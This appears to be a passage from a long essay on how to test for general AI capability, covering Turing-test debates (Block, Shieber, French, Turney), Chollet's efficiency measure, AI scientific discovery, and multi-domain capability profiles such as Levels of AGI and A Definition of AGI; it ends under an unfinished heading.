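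If Zahavy is right, a training cutoff of 1911 is too late. Einstein had his crucial thought, that a person in free fall doesn't feel gravity, in 1907, and he published the principle he drew from it that year. A model trained on physics up to 1911 could therefore read one of the assumptions that Zahavy considers hard to reach. It would still have to find the curved geometry and the equations, which took Einstein until 1915, but a cutoff before 1907 would test more of the discovery.

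The bending of starlight would be a good way to mark the answer. General relativity predicts that light grazing the Sun bends by

$$\delta = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75 \text{ arcseconds}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light, and M and R are the Sun's mass and radius. Einstein published a figure of 0.83 arcseconds in 1911, before he had the full theory. A model that gave 0.83 might only be repeating him, while one that derived 1.75, and also got Mercury's 43 arcseconds without adjusting anything to fit, would have gone beyond its sources. The examiners wouldn't need to wait for an eclipse, because they already know the answer.

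Several people have trained models on old text, but their published results are still far from rediscovering relativity. The largest such model in April 2026 was probably talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (2026) cites Hassabis's question as an example of what such models could test, but talkie itself is unsuitable because its training text includes the 15 years after general relativity. In one experiment, the researchers showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of computer code and asked for new programs. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. The best was a program for decoding a simple cipher, which talkie produced by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus.

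Smaller models have more suitable training cutoff dates. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with talkie's 13 billion, and its training text ends just before special relativity was published. A related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, received extra training on physics texts from before 1900. Its developers started from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text because the standard base model's training text included some later material.

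Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Levine and colleagues describe models like theirs as free of contamination by design, but talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations because their filter missed some later text. They also used two modern Claude models to train it for conversation. Even one paragraph of a misdated encyclopaedia entry could teach a model about relativity.

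A failure wouldn't show much either, because the model might be too small or might never have read the right physics. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. GPT-1905 and talkie also learned mainly from English text, while Einstein published in German.

### Requirements from the case against current agents

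In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models and better software around them won't be enough for unaided research. They limit the claim to the natural sciences, because software can check a mathematical proof in seconds, while making a new material can take months. They accept that agents are already useful assistants. Their four objections to current agents suggest what a good test should include.

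First, people still choose the problems, and when they use AI they tend to choose what is easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63%. This evidence concerns scientists using AI tools, so it doesn't show that an autonomous agent would choose badly. Researchers could test that by giving an agent a whole field, such as batteries, with no target to optimise. Experts could then compare its choice of problem with human proposals without knowing which was which. A rough version of this test is already possible. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft together, which took them hours. People then needed weeks to check the work.

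Published papers also leave out much of what scientists know, including failed experiments and the small adjustments that make a procedure work. In one study that Bisht and colleagues cite, a model trained on failed attempts to make certain crystals chose better conditions than experienced chemists. This suggests better records could fix part of the problem. A test should include procedures that fail for undocumented reasons, and score whether the agent finds the fault or abandons a dead end.

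The third objection is that training models to give answers people like pushes them towards conventional ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses that extended 102 scientific papers, with ten answers per model for each paper, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On the materials science papers, answers from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from the same model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of from one model increased the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. But ten scientists extending the same paper would also tend to propose similar ideas, so the result needs to be compared with hypotheses written by people.

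A test for this weakness needs a problem on which the evidence contradicts the accepted view. In 1982, for example, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible according to textbooks, and he later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. The test should also include cases where the accepted view is right, or a machine could pass by disagreeing with everything.

Finally, most benchmarks reward one correct prediction instead of a long investigation in which results change the next question. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. A good test should therefore use real experiments and score whether the agent changes its mind when it should. Bisht and colleagues also say that current agents can't feed physical results back into the models behind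 their predictions. According to The News International, Yale physicists have automated part of this process by having Claude control laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collect the data. But people designed that experiment so that a machine could control every input and output.

Bisht and colleagues also want agents to register each hypothesis publicly before testing it. This would help with any of these tests, because examiners could see how many hypotheses an agent tried before it succeeded.

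Bisht and colleagues found that the underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in agents' success, while the software around it explained only 1.5%. They use this finding to answer the objection that better models will overcome these problems. The finding is a good argument against relying on better software, but it seems to support the objection.

Another reply is that human scientists are biased and stubborn too. Bisht and colleagues say that the right comparison is with science as a whole, where other people repeat experiments and criticise mistakes. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to hand research over to machines, but it is too demanding for an indicator of AGI, because no individual scientist has to match the whole of science to count as generally intelligent.

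## The objection that a pass can come without general capability

The case for either test depends on the assumption that a machine without general capability would almost never pass. Critics have imagined a machine that passes a Turing test by looking up its replies, and have pointed to real systems that make important discoveries but can do little else. Other critics worry instead that a very capable machine would fail a Turing test because it never had a human childhood.

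### A stored reply to every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent, because how the machine produces the behaviour also matters. Human judges can be gullible, as ELIZA showed, or prejudiced against a machine with a machine-like style, so Block first makes the test harder to criticise by removing the judge. He supposes instead that someone has defined a "sensible" reply. The view he wants to refute is that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type, including things nobody ever does type.

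He then describes a machine that meets this condition. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge responds, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

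Block's machine would pass any one-hour test, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and stored it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. His games look brilliant but are no evidence of how well he plays chess.

The machine also lacks general capability, because it can do only what its programmers prepared it to do. They have prepared it for everything that fits into an hour, so a one-hour test can't reveal any gaps, but the machine would have no replies after that.

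The obvious objection is the size of the list. Suppose that only ten words would make a sensible continuation at each point in a conversation. A conversation of 1,000 words could then go 10<sup>1000</sup> ways. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on every atom would run out of atoms once conversations were longer than 80 words. Block considers a larger estimate, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour:

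$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

He also describes a smaller machine that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of branches depends only on the judge's words. If the judge types half of the 1,000 words in the first example, this machine needs 10<sup>500</sup> branches, which is still far too many to store.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His argument works against a definition of intelligence, but it is much weaker against the use of a test as an indicator, because a machine that nobody can build doesn't produce any false passes.

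Block's suggestions for shrinking the machine matter more in practice. The judge and contestants could restrict themselves to Basic English, which has 850 words. The machine also wouldn't have to converse perfectly, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Block imagines a hybrid that stores fairly few conversations and handles everything else with tricks like ELIZA's. He admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but they may be enough for a short test.

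*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds. It accepts that his machine lacks intelligence, but holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows this. If so, his example doesn't show that testers need to look inside a machine.

### What limits on storage rule out

Shieber agrees with Block that the lookup machine is logically possible. In reply, he adds one physical assumption, that the universe can store only a limited amount of information, and uses the idea of an interactive proof from computer science.

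In an interactive proof, one party becomes convinced of a claim by asking questions that the other could answer reliably only if the claim were true. Suppose Peter claims that two large diagrams of dots and lines are different, not the same diagram drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one, redraws it with the dots moved around, and asks him which one she started with. If the diagrams differ, Peter can work it out, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Victoria can't be certain that Peter's claim is true, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

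Shieber applies similar reasoning to repeated Turing tests. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of k tests, which the judge has picked at random from all possible tests. The probability of this happening if the machine could handle no more than half of all possible tests is less than

$$e^{-k/16}$$

This is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. (For 300 tests Shieber gives 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) A manageable number of tests can therefore provide strong evidence about the vast number that nobody will run.

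A machine that knew the questions in advance could answer them from a short list. But to handle half of all possible questions from memory, it would need a table half the size of Block's, and halving 10<sup>1000</sup> makes no practical difference. Shieber generously allows the universe 10<sup>200</sup> bits of storage. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each extra character. That number passes 10<sup>200</sup> at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the number of plausible texts would exceed that at about 800 words.

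The weak point in Shieber's argument is the random choice of tests. Real judges ask about jobs and holidays far more often than about how to get a piano down a spiral staircase, so a machine with good replies to common questions will look more capable than it is. Shieber notes that judges who adapt their questions to earlier answers could in theory make fewer errors than random sampling would. His argument therefore works best for a difficult Turing test, where the judge looks for questions the machine can't answer.

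Shieber also gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so that both judges are talking to an intelligent person. The organisers therefore have to make sure the machine can't consult anyone. Outsiders can't rely on a transcript either, since they don't know whether the judge deliberately kept to subjects the machine handles well.

Shieber says that he has only defeated Block's argument, and that another argument might still show that passing isn't sufficient for intelligence. His calculation rules out machines that memorise whole conversations. A language model clearly isn't one of these, because a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, far fewer than 10<sup>1000</sup>. It must produce most of its replies by a method that also works for conversations it has never seen, and defenders of the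 test can fairly count this in the test's favour.

A method can work on new conversations and still be shallow. A table of the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers has 8.1 billion entries. A learner could replace the table with the rule for carrying digits, which also works for fifty-digit numbers. Or it could learn a set of shortcuts that get the last digit right and the total roughly right but fail on longer sums. Both take far less space than the table, so limiting storage would rule out the table without showing which of the two the learner had found. A judge could ask for a fifty-digit sum, but a wrong answer might make the machine seem more human.

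Block himself describes compact machines that would pass, such as a computer that simulates all your neurons. He originally thought such a machine was arguably unintelligent, but according to Shieber he later said this claim went too far. Whether the machine is intelligent hardly matters for a test of general capability, because a simulation that solves every problem you can solve has your competence.

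*The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, gives a more practical reason to expect false passes. It appeals to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it to make decisions, because others then work on raising their scores. The post's author would bet that the first machine to pass will lack the quality the test is supposed to detect. Builders who train a machine for the test will keep whatever gets it past the judges, which might include making typing errors and changing the subject. A pass by a system that nobody had trained for the test would therefore be better evidence.

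### Questions that only a human life prepares for

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepts that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent. He objects that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass, so a highly capable machine may fail.

Robert French imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flight is, so they decide that a machine definitely flies if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because it tests for flying like a seagull rather than for flight in general.

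French thinks judges can expose a machine with what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on associations that people build unconsciously. For example, someone who has just seen "bread" recognises "butter" as a word more quickly than someone who has just seen "dog". The judge could measure such differences in a group of people the day before the test, then see which contestant's timings are closer to theirs.

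If this seems unfair, the judge can ask more ordinary questions. On a scale of 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear? How good is a grand piano as a wheelbarrow, or a pile of dry leaves as a hiding place? Dictionaries don't mention that leaves are good to hide in, but most people would give them a few points from childhood experience. French argues that nobody can ban these questions without also banning the ones that test analogy and classification, which any test of general intelligence needs. Typed answers could also reveal differences in the body, since a person with eyes on his knees would think differently about long trousers and crowded hallways.

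Peter Turney, in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001), replied that people have left many of these associations in their writing. He used a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages to estimate how often a name beginning with "Flu" appeared near a relevant word. For the teddy bear, he calculated

$$P(\text{Flu*} \mid \text{bear}) = \frac{\text{pages with "bear" near "Flu*", and "teddy"}}{\text{pages with "bear" and "teddy"}} = \frac{421}{508{,}833} \approx 0.00083$$

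The corresponding figures were 0.00018 for an accountant in a W. C. Fields film and 0.00008 for a glamorous actress. On a scale of 1 to 10, the bear rated 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1, the order French had predicted. Turney fixed his method for each question before searching, so he couldn't adjust it to get the answer he wanted. But the actress's score is based on a single page, and the bear's probably comes largely from mentions of bears called Fluffy.

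French's side answered that the program had only looked successful. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* argues that it failed even on simple questions of this kind because it didn't understand context or how the things in a question relate to each other. A clever judge could also expose a program that answered many of them correctly.

Language models learn much richer patterns than Turney's program did, but researchers still find differences between them and people. *HLB* (2024) tested whether reading an ambiguous word such as "post" in one sense makes that sense more likely to come to mind later. After such a prompt, 20% of people gave the job-related meaning of "post", compared with 52% of responses from Llama-3.1-70B. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) compared associations to emotional words in Slovene. For the word meaning "dangerous",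 models produced near-synonyms such as "risky" and "hazardous", while people offered "man" and "dog". *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in Slovene and English in which models gave significantly more responses with no apparent connection to the cue than people did. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), people's associations predicted independent ratings of words' emotional meaning and concreteness better than those from two small models did.

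These results support French, though less strongly than they might seem to. The models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and the studies compare whole groups of answers, while a judge has to identify one contestant. French's scoring rule could even favour the machine. He tells the judge to pick as human the contestant whose ratings are closer to the average of the people polled. If individuals typically differ from that average by two points and a bland machine differs from it by one, the judge will pick the machine. The judge would do better to look for answers that vary as much as a real person's.

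*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal example that shows what both sides get right. In its version of the test, any system can be the target of the imitation, and another copy of the target is the judge. Suppose the judge asks for a password that all copies of the target know. Even a much more capable imitator will fail because it doesn't know the password. But if it can question a copy beforehand, it can learn the password and then imitate the target perfectly. French's questions work like a very long password, because they test knowledge that people gain by living. French and Turney disagree about how much of that knowledge people have written down.

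Defenders of the test can also accept most of French's argument, because their case doesn't require capable machines to pass every time. Suppose his questions cut the pass rate of capable systems from 60% to 6%, and that of incapable ones from 2% to 0.1%. If an observer initially gives a machine a 10% chance of having general capability, a pass would raise that to about 87%, compared with 77% without his questions. A failure would lower it only to about 9.5%. His questions would therefore make passes rarer but stronger evidence of general capability, while failures would provide almost no evidence against it.

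That is a serious drawback for anyone who uses the test to forecast the effects of AI. An AI could transform the economy, or even become able to take over the world, while a good judge could still identify it in conversation. An AI could also pass the test and have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or because it cost more than the workers it would replace. Some forecasters would prefer to predict the consequences directly. Barnett, who wrote the long adversarial test on Metaculus, also wrote a question about the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its level in every earlier year. But economic measures tend to lag behind what the best systems can do, and GDP hardly reflects the value of free products like Wikipedia. Tests remain useful as an earlier signal, as long as nobody treats a failure as proof that a system is weak.

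### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Suppose two people pass a driving test on the same route. One had ten lessons around town, and the other practised that route 400 times. They have shown the same skill, but most people would expect the first driver to cope better in an unfamiliar city.

The AI researcher François Chollet builds his account of intelligence on this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. He proposes to measure how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. Without the technical detail, his formula averages the following quantity over many tasks:

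$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ a lot from those the system has practised. A system therefore scores well if it handles unfamiliar situations after little preparation.

Language models have had a lot of practice at conversation. A person who took in 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 700 million words in 20 years. Even talkie, a fairly small model, learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English, a few hundred times as much. When a model chats convincingly about divorce or football, a judge can't easily tell whether it could handle a subject that people had written very little about.

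A judge with two hours can test this by teaching the contestants something new. She might invent a card game in which red cards change value whenever someone plays a seven, explain it once, and play a few rounds. If she then changes a rule, a contestant who has understood the game should adapt quickly. Chollet's ARC puzzles use the same idea, giving the solver a few worked examples of an unfamiliar rule to apply to a new case. Free questioning can therefore measure some of what Chollet cares about, but judges have to choose questions that test it, because most small talk doesn't measure how well a contestant learns something new.

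Chollet's efficiency measure is hard to apply when comparing people with models, because people have built-in knowledge from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how to count it on the same scale as a model's training text. Efficiency also matters little for some jobs. An employer who needs someone to answer phones won't mind if a machine took a million times as much practice as a person, as long as it does the job. Efficiency matters more for robust AGI, because its definition includes unfamiliar tasks that nobody has trained the system to do in advance.

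### Discoveries by special-purpose systems

Scientific discovery has the same problem, and there are real examples of false passes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over decades. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work, yet AlphaFold can't explain why anyone would want to know a protein's shape, plan an experiment or repair a tap. If the test is only whether a machine can produce a result worthy of a Nobel Prize, AlphaFold arguably passes with hardly any breadth.

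Defenders can reply that AlphaFold didn't do autonomous research. People chose the problem, gathered the data, designed the system and recognised that the answer mattered. Kitano's distinction between automation and autonomy would exclude it for the same reason. This is a good reply, but it makes the machine's share of the work leading up to a discovery the main evidence, rather than the discovery itself.

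AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is harder to dismiss. Its Gemini language models propose changes to a computer program, another program scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

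AlphaEvolve has much more breadth than AlphaFold, but for all these problems someone can write a program that scores any proposed answer. AlphaEvolve can therefore try a huge number of changes and keep the ones that improve the score. That method doesn't work for deciding whether a strange reading comes from a new particle or a loose cable, because nobody has a program that can check which explanation is right.

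Testers could ask for more breadth by requiring one system to make discoveries in several unrelated fields. A developer might respond by putting a protein predictor, a theorem prover and a search program for new materials behind a single chat window. Metaculus's composite question tries to prevent this by requiring the system to explain its answers. A similar rule for research would exclude AlphaFold, but it might not exclude AlphaEvolve, whose language models could probably explain why saving one multiplication in 49 is useful. The testers would also have to include problems that nobody can score automatically, where the system has to work out for itself what counts as a good answer.

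## The case for a profile of abilities instead of one decisive test

The Nobel Prize for AlphaFold is misleading only if we use one result to decide whether a machine has general capability. Some researchers prefer to consider many results together, but they disagree about what those results show. Four academics at UC San Diego think the results already show that language models have general intelligence. Others want a separate score for each ability, because a system can be excellent at one and very bad at another.

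### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues say the evidence is clear that it does. They don't look for one definitive test. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes it, they sort the evidence into three tiers, much as people judge each other's intelligence. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his colleagues say the best language models have reached the first two tiers.

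They don't require the superhuman tier because hardly any human reaches it. They also use comparisons with humans to answer the objections that models invent facts and have no bodies. They point out that people have false memories, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

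The comparison with individual humans is a weaker argument against requiring ordinary research. Thousands of doctoral students finish a project every year without revolutionising their field, so requiring the same of a machine wouldn't set a standard that nearly all humans fail.

The tiers are also much stronger evidence if success on one doesn't make the others easy for a system without general capability. As an invented example, suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that a system has general capability, and that capable systems are 3 times as likely as incapable ones to converse well, 4 times as likely to win olympiad medals and 4 times as likely to solve PhD-level problems. If these results are independent, the ratios multiply to 48, and success on all three raises the estimate to 84%. But if an incapable model that converses well usually does well on the other two, perhaps because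 people have written so much about all three, the later ratios might be only 1.2 each. The estimate then rises to just 32%.

One published reply objects to treating people and language models as black boxes and comparing their outputs. The concept of intelligence came from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. This doesn't show that models lack general capability, since understanding how a machine works doesn't make it less capable. But knowing how much practice a model has had does affect how to interpret its results, for the reason Chollet gives.

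Another reply is that human-level intelligence is a collection of interrelated abilities, so the answer to the question in the title may be yes in one sense and no in another. If so, the useful question is which abilities a model has.

### Performance and generality on one grid

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out a grid of performance and generality called "Levels of AGI". An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and the Go program AlphaGo is an example of a narrow Virtuoso.

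A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and her colleagues thought ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so they called it Emerging AGI.

Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test as a measure of AGI because models already pass some versions, and because it often shows how easy people are to fool. They are also wary of short lists of tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has suggested five, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these might show a system isn't an AGI, but doubt that passing them all would show that it is one.

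The grid's standard for "Competent" is surprisingly high. It compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so the system's English writing is compared with that of literate, fluent English speakers. A system that matched the median skilled adult on most tasks might translate Welsh like a Welsh speaker, check a lease like a solicitor and read an X-ray like a radiologist, which no single person can do. A system could therefore satisfy the San Diego argument, which compares it with individuals, long before it became a Competent AGI.

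### Ten scores instead of one

Morris and her colleagues say that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors propose one in *A Definition of AGI*. They start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. They choose ten domains, give each a maximum of 10 points, and define AGI as a total of 100.

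| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a short list after adding a number | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
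| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when answering questions | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58, but the domain scores in the table add up to 57. The scores date from October 2025, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. People grade the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different graders may reach different totals.

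GPT-5's profile is much more informative than its total score because it shows that the model got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Users can partly make up for the missing memory by putting a whole codebase or a long conversation into the model's working memory. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they can make a system look more general than it is. They may be enough for a task that takes an afternoon but fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

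The San Diego group could reply that some people with brain injuries can't form new long-term memories either, and nobody says they lack general intelligence. That is a fair objection to a definition that requires 100 points, especially since most graduates haven't mastered every domain, as that score requires. The objection is less helpful for robust AGI, because someone who forgets every new colleague by the next morning may reason very well but would struggle in most unfamiliar jobs.

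To find out what ordinary people would score, testers have to give them the same tasks as the machine. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons of this kind. It uses a different list of ten abilities and proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same private tasks as the machine under the same conditions. For each ability, testers would report the percentage of people the machine beats, with a range of uncertainty. That range matters because a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

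They describe a system above the human median on all ten abilities as matching at least half the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but far fewer than half of people would be above the median on everything. If the abilities were unrelated, the share would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.1\%$$

People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Even so, if scores on ten abilities followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only 1 in 11 people would be above the median on all ten. A machine that was above the median on all of them would therefore be more consistently able than most people.

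### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two invented systems both score 70 on the ten-domain test.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8 | 10 |
| Working memory | 10 | 9 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 9 |
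| Auditory processing | 8 | 0 |
| Speed | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **70** | **70** |

System A would probably pass a two-hour typed Turing test. It writes well, knows about everyday life and can remember the whole conversation. But it would probably fail at six months of autonomous research, because in June it wouldn't remember which experiments had failed in March. It could keep notes, but it would have to reread them every day as they grew longer, and it might still miss the relevant entry.

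System B can remember the failed experiments, reason about them and read the graphs. It has full marks for science within general knowledge but hardly any for popular culture, and it writes clumsily, so an expert judge would probably identify it as a machine within minutes. It has a much better chance of passing the research test, but its scores don't guarantee this. None of the ten domains measures whether it can choose a question worth six months' work. Burnell and colleagues also leave creativity off their list because people disagree about what counts as high quality, though they include some of the abilities behind creativity. A profile may therefore predict which systems will fail at research better than it predicts which will succeed.

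A different summary wouldn't necessarily separate the two systems. If 5 points corresponds to the median skilled adult, each system reaches that level in eight of the ten domains, so both would count as Competent AGI on the Levels grid. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, which penalises low scores heavily, gives zero for both. Only the separate scores show that one system can't remember yesterday and the other can't hear.

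### Measurement without pass marks or human judges

In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia, also argues against using human performance as the goal. He points out that when machines reach the human score on a benchmark, people usually replace it with a harder one and start again.

Scores above the human level can also be hard to interpret. One system scored 999,990 points at Pac-Man, compared with 266,330 for the best human score Hernández-Orallo cites and 15,693 for an average player. The machine's score is about 4 times the first and 64 times the second, but that doesn't mean it is 4 or 64 times better at the game. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales that don't depend on people. Predictions of brain cancer, for example, can be checked against whether patients develop the disease within a certain period, so a machine can be measurably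 better than every doctor.

He objects to human judges partly because they easily see understanding where there is none. They also struggle to set and mark hard enough problems as machines improve. For example, checking a translation of a poem takes much more skill than checking that a robot has left a maze.

He proposes "adversarial testing", in which another machine asks the questions and uses each answer to choose the next one. This tester isn't trying to make the system fail, which it could do by asking only impossible questions. It looks for questions that reveal the most. If a system has probability p of answering correctly, the information in the result, measured in bits, is

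$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A question gives the tester 1 bit of information when the system has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, but only about 0.29 bits when the chance is 95%, so one well-chosen question can be as informative as three or four easy ones. A tester might start with three-step logic puzzles, move up to six steps if the system solves them, and settle on five if it then starts making mistakes. This gives an estimate of how hard a puzzle the system can handle, and the tester can repeat the process for other abilities.

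This should work well where software can generate and check the problems. It is much less convincing for tact or humour, where a machine tester might have the same blind spots as the machine it is testing. Hernández-Orallo leaves open how much intelligence a tester needs, and accepts that it is hard to avoid using people as a reference in translation. Testing without a human comparison also means no longer asking whether a machine is as capable as a person, which he would consider progress. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises a *Science* article that apparently takes the same view, since it objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

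### Who chooses the abilities

The main criticism of profiles is that somebody has to decide which abilities to include and how much each one counts. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed 10 points out of 100 but theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, only 2, although other social skills count towards other domains. Burnell and her colleagues include social cognition among their ten abilities but leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware. Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, lists 14 abilities. Somebody also has to decide whether to include physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten-domain definition leaves out six physical or sensory domains that are in the human model it is based on. Harnad, who wants to test robots, would presumably include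 them.

The weights can change the total a lot. GPT-5 scores 57 when all ten domains count equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each count double, it scores 66. If long-term memory storage makes up 30% of the total and the other nine domains share the rest equally, it scores 44. A company that wanted its model to look closer to AGI could choose the weighting that gives 66 and defend it respectably. The same worry applies to the Levels grid. Aguilera Briones notes that the choice and revision of its benchmarks remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the grid, and that no fixed procedure governs changes.

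*A Definition of AGI* describes equal weights as only one reasonable choice and recommends publishing the whole profile. A hospital can then give more weight to avoiding invented facts, and a film studio to vision, without anyone repeating the tests. The profile still leaves out abilities that nobody measured. The theory behind the ten domains helps with this problem because it is based on a large body of test results from people, but abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

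A Turing test has the same problem, though it is harder to see. A judge who spends 90 minutes of a two-hour conversation on films and none on arithmetic has also decided how much each ability counts, and nobody can recalculate her verdict with different weights.

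## Does longer or more expert questioning expose the machine?

Nobody appears to have run a full-length Turing test with expert judges yet, so the evidence comes from more modest experiments. In these, extra minutes made little difference for judges who mostly made small talk, but some strong judges needed only about three exchanges to identify the machine.

### Five minutes, then fifteen

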